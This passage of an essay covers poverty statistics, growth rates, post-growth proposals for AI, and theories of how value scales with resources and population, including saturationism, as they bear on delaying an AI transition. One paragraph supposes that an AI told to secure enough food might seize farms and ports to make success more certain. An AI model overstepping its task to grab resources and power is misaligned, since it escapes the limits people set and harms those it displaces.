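They also make different assumptions about how much people will share. Hickel and Sullivan want rich countries to produce fewer sport utility vehicles, mansions and casinos, and to use the labour and materials for things people need. Roser's minimum includes a fall in rich countries' incomes, but he doesn't expect one. Both sides agree that poor countries have to produce much more, but disagree about whether rich countries will produce less to offset it, which depends more on voters than on economics.

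Lant Pritchett, a development economist, doubts that poor countries should wait for redistribution. In *The case for sustained, rapid, inclusive-enough economic growth*, he points out that many countries have greatly reduced poverty through growth without reducing inequality.

Hickel and Sullivan also reject the $30 line itself, because what a person can do with $30 depends on the price of essentials. In the United States, $30 may not cover rent, transport and health care. In a country with free hospitals and cheap public housing, a person could live decently on less. They cite the economist Robert Allen, who found that a similar basket of bare necessities cost the equivalent of $1.74 a day in Zimbabwe and $4.02 in France, even after the usual adjustment for price differences between countries.

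China is their most striking case. By the World Bank's method, extreme poverty there fell from 88% in 1981 to zero by 2018. Measured by the cost of basic needs, it averaged only 5.6% in the 1980s, when the state kept food and housing cheap, then peaked at 68% during the market reforms of the 1990s. The estimates depend heavily on which prices are used, and the second method may understate poverty in the 1980s, because a family that had used up its ration couldn't benefit from the low official price of rice.

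### The poorest today

The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, in 2021 prices. It estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world, did so in 2024, and projects that the share will fall to 9.8% in 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview puts the number for 2026 at 811 million, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. Economic growth in East and South Asia accounted for most of that fall. Progress has almost stopped, and unless growth per person speeds up, the Bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than today.

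Many more people are above this line but far from comfortable. In 2025, 3.7 billion people lived on less than $8.30 a day, according to the World Bank's *Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025). An October 2026 update from Our World in Data reports that fewer than 2% of people in South Asia are now extremely poor, but more than 80% live on between $3 and $10 a day. In sub-Saharan Africa, 43% are extremely poor. Around 80% of the world's people live on less than $30 a day.

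The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption has risen by about 70% since 1990, but by only 10% among the extremely poor. The gap is partly due to how extreme poverty is defined. Anyone whose consumption rises above $3 a day leaves the group, so the group's average can never pass $3. But that average has also fallen over the past decade, which is more worrying because the definition doesn't explain it.

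The shortfall in consumption among the extremely poor is now small compared with the world's resources. The average extremely poor person consumes $1.95 a day, so raising all 811 million to $3 would take about $850 million a day. That is about half of one per cent of world consumption, which is roughly $180 billion a day, or $22 per person. Closing the shortfall would be harder than this suggests, since many of the poorest live in war zones or in places without working banks, and the transfers would have to continue every year. But ending the worst poverty doesn't require a much larger world economy.

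### How long a fivefold rise takes

Lifting most people above the rich-country line is another matter. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g takes ln(M)/ln(1 + g) years to become M times as large:

| Yearly growth | Years to become 2.7 times as large | Years to become 5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 81 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 65 |
| 5% | 20 | 33 |
| 10% | 10 | 17 |

The World Bank expects the world economy to grow by 2.5% in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*). At that rate, output would take 65 years to rise fivefold. At the 10% growth that some economists model for advanced AI, it would take 17 years. With faster growth, output would also need to rise less, because the population would have less time to increase. With no population growth, Roser's Danish target requires an economy about 3.5 times as large, which 10% growth would produce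 in 13 years.

A short delay matters much less than the difference between these growth rates. If the economy grew at 2% for five years and at 10% from then on, it would be five times as large after 21 years instead of 17. Four more years of poverty would seriously harm billions of people. But if a pause became permanent and growth stayed at 2%, the wait would be 64 years longer than with no pause. Someone who mainly wants everyone to have enough can accept a short delay that makes the transition safer, but has strong reason to fear a permanent one.

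Poor countries can also keep benefiting from existing AI models during a pause. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls AI a rare path to greater prosperity for developing economies and recommends cheap tools that work through text messages and basic phones. Farmers already use AI to get better weather forecasts, and teachers use it to prepare lessons.

### An economy that aims at enough

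In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues think the goal of endless growth is one of the dangers of AI. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that wealthy countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that companies competing for profit will build AI that serves profit, whatever safety techniques they use. They want societies to develop AI in an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits.

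One proposal is to replace optimising with satisficing, or reaching several minimum levels at once without pushing any single aim to an extreme. It is guided by the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a ring-shaped diagram. The inner edge marks the least that people need of things such as food, health and education, and the outer edge marks how much pressure the environment can take. Humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people still lack essentials.

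Several of their policies would directly affect the pace of AI. They suggest capping data centres' energy use, or computing power itself. They worry that more efficient technology alone would not reduce resource use, because people tend to respond by producing and consuming more. They would favour specialised tools over autonomous AI agents, turn the leading AI companies into non-profits, and perhaps create an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

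They also want governments to guarantee jobs in areas such as care, education and environmental restoration. They compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. In estimates from 2023, that pattern weakened or reversed, because language models can do parts of the work of teachers and therapists. A basic income would replace the pay from such jobs but might leave people without a purpose.

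Their strongest point is that a lower growth target could ease the pressure on companies to outgrow their competitors, which leaves less time for safety work. But profit isn't the only reason to race. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons as fast as it could, even though it had no shareholders.

They are less convincing when they say developing AI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. Developers train language models to predict text, solve problems and follow instructions, and a company's desire for profit doesn't automatically become its model's goal. An AI with a modest goal could also be dangerous. If someone told it to make sure everyone had enough food, it might seize farms and ports to make success slightly more certain. The outer edge of the Doughnut would limit the resources it used, but people would have to add separate limits on its power.

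Their case also depends partly on the claim that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. That claim is stronger than the survey evidence supports.

### Rank and rising wants

Keynes's relative needs create a problem for any plan to stop once people have enough. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called goods that depend on rank "positional". If a school has a hundred places and a thousand families want them, doubling every family's income still leaves nine hundred without a place. People would keep competing for such goods after meeting all their material needs, and many would keep working long hours to do so.

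This is a problem for anyone who expects sufficiency to bring contentment, but it isn't an argument for growth, because growth can't increase the number of people who rank first. It may be a reason to tax spending on status, as the Skidelskys propose. The same logic applies to the AI race, in which each country wants a more capable system than its rival has, so no level of capability is enough for a country that fears being second.

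People also want more as they become richer. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The decent-living standard now includes a laptop and an internet connection, neither of which existed in 1930. If researchers revise it in 2080, they may add things that only billionaires can buy today, or that don't exist yet.

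Post-growth writers answer that advertising creates many of these wants, and that communities can decide together what is enough. This seems reasonable for fashion and larger cars, but less so for laptops, which people need to apply for jobs once everyone else has one. A sensible threshold would have to move as society changes, so no one could use it to decide when growth should stop for good.

A society that always puts growth first may never enjoy the results. Keynes illustrated this with a Lewis Carroll story about a professor who never has to pay his tailor, because each year he persuades him to wait another year for the bill to double.

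### Medicine and research

A society could have enough goods and still have good reason to want better medicine, because comfortable people still get cancer and longer life keeps its value much better than extra consumption does. Hickel and Sullivan don't oppose seeking better medicine, and their estimates leave more than half of the world's energy and materials for research and other uses.

But a steady research budget may not be enough, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose research starts at 3% of output and has to grow by 4% a year to keep discoveries coming at the same rate. After fifty years, it would take 21% of an economy that had not grown, compared with 8% of one that had grown by 2% a year. A country without growth would have to keep cutting its other consumption to sustain medical progress.

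AI could weaken this objection by making research much cheaper. O'Neill and colleagues support a proposal for "scientist AI", a system that explains the world without acting in it, and cite the protein-prediction program AlphaFold as an example of AI that helps researchers. If such tools could do most of the research, a flat economy might still make rapid medical progress. But building them would take money, which now comes mostly from investors who expect the companies they fund to grow.

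### Politics without growth

Growth makes it easier to help the poor without taking anything from the rich. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives a quarter of its income. After ten years of 2% growth, total income is 22% higher, and giving all of the increase to the poorer half would raise its income by nearly 90%. Without growth, a government would have to take 29% of the richer half's income to achieve the same improvement, and few elected governments could survive doing that.

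In a 2005 book, Friedman argued that people become more tolerant and generous when their living standards are rising, and more hostile to outsiders when living standards stagnate. If he is right, a country that gave up growth might find it harder to agree on the sharing that a sufficiency policy needs.

Defenders of post-growth can reply that growth makes sharing easier but doesn't guarantee it, and that rich countries have often let most of the gains go to people already well off. They also point out that growth in wealthy countries has been slowing for decades, so politicians there may have to learn to govern without much of it. Rapid growth from AI would remove that pressure, but it could also leave a few owners with enough power to refuse to share.

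Relations between countries may be harder to manage. Mill thought a country must keep up with its neighbours' production to stay independent, which is harder when that production includes AI that could win a war. The international laboratory that O'Neill and colleagues suggest would ease this pressure if every leading country joined, but they don't explain why the country in the lead would join.

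## Whether a whole civilisation can have enough

Beyond some point, another house or car adds almost nothing to a person's life. But a civilisation can use new resources to support more people, and if each of them has a good life, it is less clear that the value of extra resources ever levels off. This matters for the pace of the transition because a civilisation that already has nearly everything worth having should take very few risks to get more.

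### One star, one galaxy, everything

The 20 billion galaxies within humanity's reach contain roughly 10^22 stars, or about 500 billion each. Suppose people settle N of those stars and life around each one is equally good. The total value could grow in at least three ways:

- Proportional value doubles whenever the number of stars doubles. It equals N.
- Levelling value rises more and more slowly but has no limit. One formula is ln(1 + N), in which each doubling eventually adds the same amount.
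- Capped value approaches a ceiling. With the formula N/(N + 1), a single star system already brings half of all the value there could ever be.

The table gives the value of each settlement as a share of the value of settling every reachable star:

| Settled | Proportional | Levelling | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 1 in 10^22 | 1.4% | 50% |
| One galaxy | 1 in 20 billion | 53% | almost 100% |
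| All reachable galaxies | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses gambles to define such shares. A future is worth half as much as the best one if having it for certain is as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. So if a civilisation with one galaxy could stake everything on getting all the others, with proportional value it should take the gamble at any chance of success above one in 20 billion. With levelling value, the chance would have to be above 53%. With capped value, the civilisation should refuse if the chance of failure were more than about two in a trillion.

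How high the ceiling is matters as much as whether there is one. If getting halfway to it took 10^24 stars, a single galaxy would again be worth only about one part in 20 billion of what humanity could achieve.

### Plenty to share

Giving most people what they want for themselves would take a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that great abundance should therefore make rivals more willing to share.

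Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources, and each values resources logarithmically. If total resources grow by half, an equal split makes each country 1.5 times as rich, while seizing 90% would make one of them 2.7 times as rich. Trying to seize 90% is worthwhile even at a 59% risk of a conflict that leaves the aggressor no richer than before. If resources grow a thousandfold, an equal split makes each country 1,000 times as rich, while seizing 90% would make one of them 1,800 times as rich, so the attempt is worthwhile only if that risk is below 8%.

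If benefit grows logarithmically with resources, the extra benefit of taking 90% is the same size in both cases, and it looks small only beside the much larger gain from sharing. Drexler acknowledges that a logarithm doesn't capture how most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. A curve that flattens faster would strengthen his argument. He also accepts that abundance doesn't satisfy a desire for power over others, and that his argument depends on countries being able to defend themselves against richer neighbours.

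*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a harder case, in which people share resources with conscious AI systems that get far more wellbeing from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much digital life as human life. A simple utilitarian would then give the digital minds everything. But if humans kept 0.01%, the result would still be 99.99% as good for the utilitarian, and perhaps 90% as good for humans as having everything. With 0.01% of the reachable stars, a population of ten billion would have 100 million stars per person.

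Such a bargain would be hard to sustain. Digital minds could multiply until they could outvote humans and an equal basic income was too small to keep a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the bargain, but recognise that it may be wrong to design someone's wishes to get their consent.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar division between people with different moral views. Those who want an ordinary, comfortable utopia could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, could have the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because the first is easy to satisfy. If two groups both valued resources in proportion to their quantity, and one wanted every galaxy full of bliss while the other wanted every galaxy full of worship, each would lose almost as much as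 the other gained.

Personal wants may not level off either. Someone might want twice as many copies of himself, or collect galaxies as others collect coins. Great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Forethought also notes that people are easier to satisfy before they are rich, because once they have the things they want most, they may value further wealth in proportion to its amount. This is a reason to agree on shares before the wealth arrives.

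### Life with nothing left to fix

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers what people would do once technology had solved every practical problem. They would lose paid work, and also the need for many things they do outside it. A runner would have no practical reason to train if a pill kept her equally fit, and a father might wonder why he should teach his daughter to read if a machine could do it better.

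Bostrom thinks a good deal could remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves goals, as mountaineers do when they climb a peak they could reach by helicopter. They could also keep traditions and promises that have value only if people carry them out themselves.

If Bostrom is right, a fairly small share of the universe, no more than one galaxy, could give everyone now alive a superb life. If people still lacked purpose, the cause would not be a shortage of resources. But his book is mainly about how good a life could be, and a civilisation also has to decide how many such lives there should be.

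### A utopia that falls short

*No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are free to live almost as they like, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Forethought argues that even this world might achieve only a small part of what was possible.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia* compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. It acknowledges a strong intuition in favour of the guaranteed utopia, but argues that this intuition is wrong.

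One argument is that a civilisation that fills only one solar system leaves nearly all the rest of the universe empty. Another is that a rich and contented society can contain a serious wrong that hardly anyone notices, as many slave-owning societies did. Its digital workers might be cheerful but have much poorer lives than they could have had. Or it might give everyone constant bliss but neglect friendship and understanding, which also matter. People who could engineer their own wishes might be fully satisfied with a mediocre world.

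Forethought suggests that a future's value may come from multiplying its scores on several measures rather than adding them. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six independent measures. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. With five independent measures, each equally likely to have any score between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

Much of that result comes from the decision to multiply the scores. Five scores of 0.8 give 0.33 when multiplied and 0.8 when averaged, and nobody has shown which method is closer to the truth. Some goods do seem to multiply, because happiness is worth nothing in a world with nobody in it. Others seem to contribute separately, since a world with dull art and happy people has not lost most of its value.

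The best uses of resources may also be far better than good ones. If the best way to use a star were a thousand times better than filling its planets with happy human lives, settling every galaxy with happy humans would achieve 0.1% of what was possible. The evidence for such large differences is thin. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

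People may still hit a narrow target by aiming for it or trading their way towards it. MacAskill once thought that a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1% of the value it could. According to Forethought, he now puts the figure at 5% to 10%.

### How many people are enough?

Part of the disagreement is about population. Suppose the same resources could support either ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 2, where zero is a life not worth living:

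| How to value a population | Ten billion at 100 | A trillion at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average wellbeing | 100 | 2 |
| Total wellbeing above a critical level of 5 | 950 billion | −3 trillion |

On the total view, a large enough number of barely good lives is better than any number of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids this and makes "enough" easy to reach, because once every life is as good as possible, populating a second planet adds nothing. But the average view also implies that creating a very happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is slightly happier.

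On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. This rules out the trillion barely good lives, but it doesn't limit how many excellent ones are worth having. On both the total and the critical-level view, value therefore grows in proportion to the number of excellent lives, and the common-sense utopia has only a tiny fraction of the value of what humanity could build. On the person-affecting view, that utopia may be enough once it includes everyone who exists.

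### Where to put a ceiling

Proportional value has the alarming implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives. Many philosophers would rather cap value, but it is hard to find a good place to set the cap.

If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it may change nothing in practice. The universe is probably far larger than the part humanity can reach, and may contain countless other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost a straight line over such a small range.

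A ceiling on humanity's own contribution makes more difference, but it causes problems when good and bad things exist together. Suppose all 10^22 stars have flourishing civilisations except one, where everyone suffers terribly. Applying the capped formula separately to good and bad makes the good worth almost 1 and the bad worth −0.5, so one miserable star system halves the total value to 0.5. Ten such systems would reduce it to 0.09.

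Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the formula avoids this, because the misery of one star hardly affects the balance. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally intense joy add up to zero, and one more happy star system raises the total to 0.5. Forethought finds this hard to believe and concludes that, on most plausible theories, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Defenders of a low ceiling can reply that a strange conclusion about a million galaxies is easier to accept than gambling away a good world at odds of 100,000 to 1.

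People who are unsure which theory is right could average them, but the result depends on how they convert the theories to a common scale. If each theory gives the best achievable future a value of 1, the proportional view has little influence over choices between ordinary futures. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This method implies that the proportional view's weight in such choices should then have fallen to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

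### Saturationism

In April 2026 MacAskill proposed a ceiling with a different basis in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, developing an idea from his work with Christian Tarsney. The argument starts with a choice between a vast population of varied, excellent lives and an equally large population of exact copies of the best-off person. The copies have higher total and average wellbeing, so standard theories favour them. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. Digital minds could make the choice real, because a civilisation could find the most efficient happy mind and copy it across the galaxies.

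On his view, called saturationism, a good experience adds less value when many similar ones exist. He compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel lit from above. Each new experience sends current to the lights over its own colour and the neighbouring colours, but every light has a maximum brightness. The total brightness of the wheel represents the value of the world.

He illustrates this with a grid of nine squares, three by three. Lives of one kind spread their wellbeing equally over their own square and all the squares that touch it, and a square with wellbeing x has a brightness of x/(x + 1). (The middle square, for barely good lives, is an exception that this example doesn't use.) Suppose a world has 24 units of wellbeing:

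| Total wellbeing | One kind of life, on a side square | Four kinds, one on each corner |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 240 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| No limit | 6 | 9 |

Ten times as much wellbeing adds only 1.1 to the uniform world, which can never get past 6. The varied world can approach 9.

MacAskill avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good lives can light only a small part of the wheel. The ceiling on value also means that a world at 90% of the maximum should refuse any bet that could end in extinction unless its chance of success is above 90%.

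The full theory has at least trillions of trillions of squares, and the value of each stays close to proportional to the number of lives in it until it contains an enormous number of similar lives. MacAskill writes in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that two blissful copies are much better than one. He also says the theory makes a near-best future a very narrow target, because even a wonderfully diverse human civilisation might leave out most possible kinds of mind. So saturationism implies that a civilisation could have enough, but only after exploring far more than one star system.

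### Does variety matter in itself?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing identical lives with varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept similar trade-offs. He adds that most people would choose a long life full of different joys over endless repeats of their best moment, even if they could never get bored. *The Reified Referent* sides with Thornley, arguing that a pattern that perhaps nobody experiences can't be valuable in itself. Bostrom makes a related distinction in *Deep Utopia* between how interesting a utopia is to look at and how good it is to live in.

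Saturationism also makes the value of a life depend on strangers. A happy child on Earth would add less value to the world if enough similar children lived in a distant galaxy. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* discusses a similar problem for another theory, known as the Egyptology objection. It seems odd that people deciding whether to have children should need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. MacAskill replies that other lives affect a life's value only if they are very similar to it and exist in huge numbers. But if the universe is infinite, every kind of experience may already exist without limit, and the simplest version of saturationism then implies that nothing anyone does makes a difference. He prefers a version in which further good lives still add an infinitely small amount of value.

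Forethought calls the handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the theory. If suffering saturates as happiness does, the first unit of misery in a square lowers the world's value by 0.5, but after 9,999 units the next one lowers it by only a hundred-millionth, even though it is just as bad for the person in pain. If suffering doesn't saturate, a tiny chance of enough misery outweighs any utopia, and the gambling problem returns.

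One complaint in a forum discussion of *The Saturation View* is that the limit on barely good lives exists only to produce the desired answer. The ceiling also needs its own defence, because each additional similar life could add less value than the last, as in a logarithm, while the total still grew without limit.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole approach. It argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living differently and arguing about it, so no theorist can set out in advance what is worth wanting. This is a good reason to distrust any plan to fill the galaxies from a formula, but people still have to compare futures to decide which experiments are worth the risk.

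### What a short delay loses

A short delay loses very little under any of these theories, even though the value of a galaxy differs enormously between them. A five-year delay puts about one billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range. This loses one billionth of the total value if value is proportional, about one part in 50 billion if it levels off, and only one part in 10^31 if it has the low ceiling. If value also adds up over time, the delay removes five good years from a future that could last billions.

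On any of these views, a slight gain in the chance of survival justifies a short delay, and a better use of the future can justify one too. If value is proportional to resources and humanity is on course to achieve 10% of the possible value, raising that to 10.1% would make up for the galaxies lost in a delay of 50 million years. Under saturationism, whether many cultures take part in settling space could matter far more than whether they start five years earlier.

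The theories differ more about what to do once a modest share is safe. If value has a low ceiling, a civilisation that has secured one galaxy can take a million years to decide about the next. It should still want the rest if value is proportional to resources, but it can be careful, because even a thousand years of preparation would lose only a tiny share of them.

All of this assumes a long future. If civilisation lasted only another thousand years, a five-year delay would take up 0.5% of that time.

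### When haste could still matter

Heavy discounting of the future changes the answer, however value grows with resources. At 2% a year, anything a thousand years away counts for less than three billionths of its full value, so someone who discounts at this rate has almost no reason to care about other galaxies and cares mainly about how soon life on Earth improves.

Rivals are a more serious problem. Forethought notes that a settled star system may be easy to defend, so whoever arrives first could keep it permanently. If a five-year delay created a 1% chance that a rival took everything and did nothing worthwhile with it, the expected loss under proportional value would be 1%, or ten million times the loss from the galaxies that drift out of reach. If the rival would use the galaxies nearly as well, most of that loss disappears. People with easily satisfied aims have a less demanding option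 than racing, because a treaty could reserve a galaxy for them and leave everyone else with only one part in 20 billion less, though they would still need some way to enforce it.

A few theories would also favour haste because they hold that value rises faster than resources, so a delay that lost a small share of resources could lose a much larger share of value. Forethought dismisses such views as very implausible. Value would also have to rise extraordinarily steeply for a short delay to matter much. If it grew with the square of resources, a five-year delay would still lose only two parts in a billion.

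Any view that counts suffering must count what continues during a delay as a loss. Farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, so if advanced technology would replace meat from animals, a five-year delay could mean 350 billion more deaths, many after miserable lives. For someone who thinks happiness has a ceiling and suffering has none, later joy may never make up for this. But that person has even more to fear from a careless transition that spreads the same treatment to other worlds. If haste added a one-in-a-billion chance of such suffering around every reachable star, the expected harm would equal that of certain suffering in ten trillion star systems. Governments could also restrict factory farming without waiting for advanced AI.
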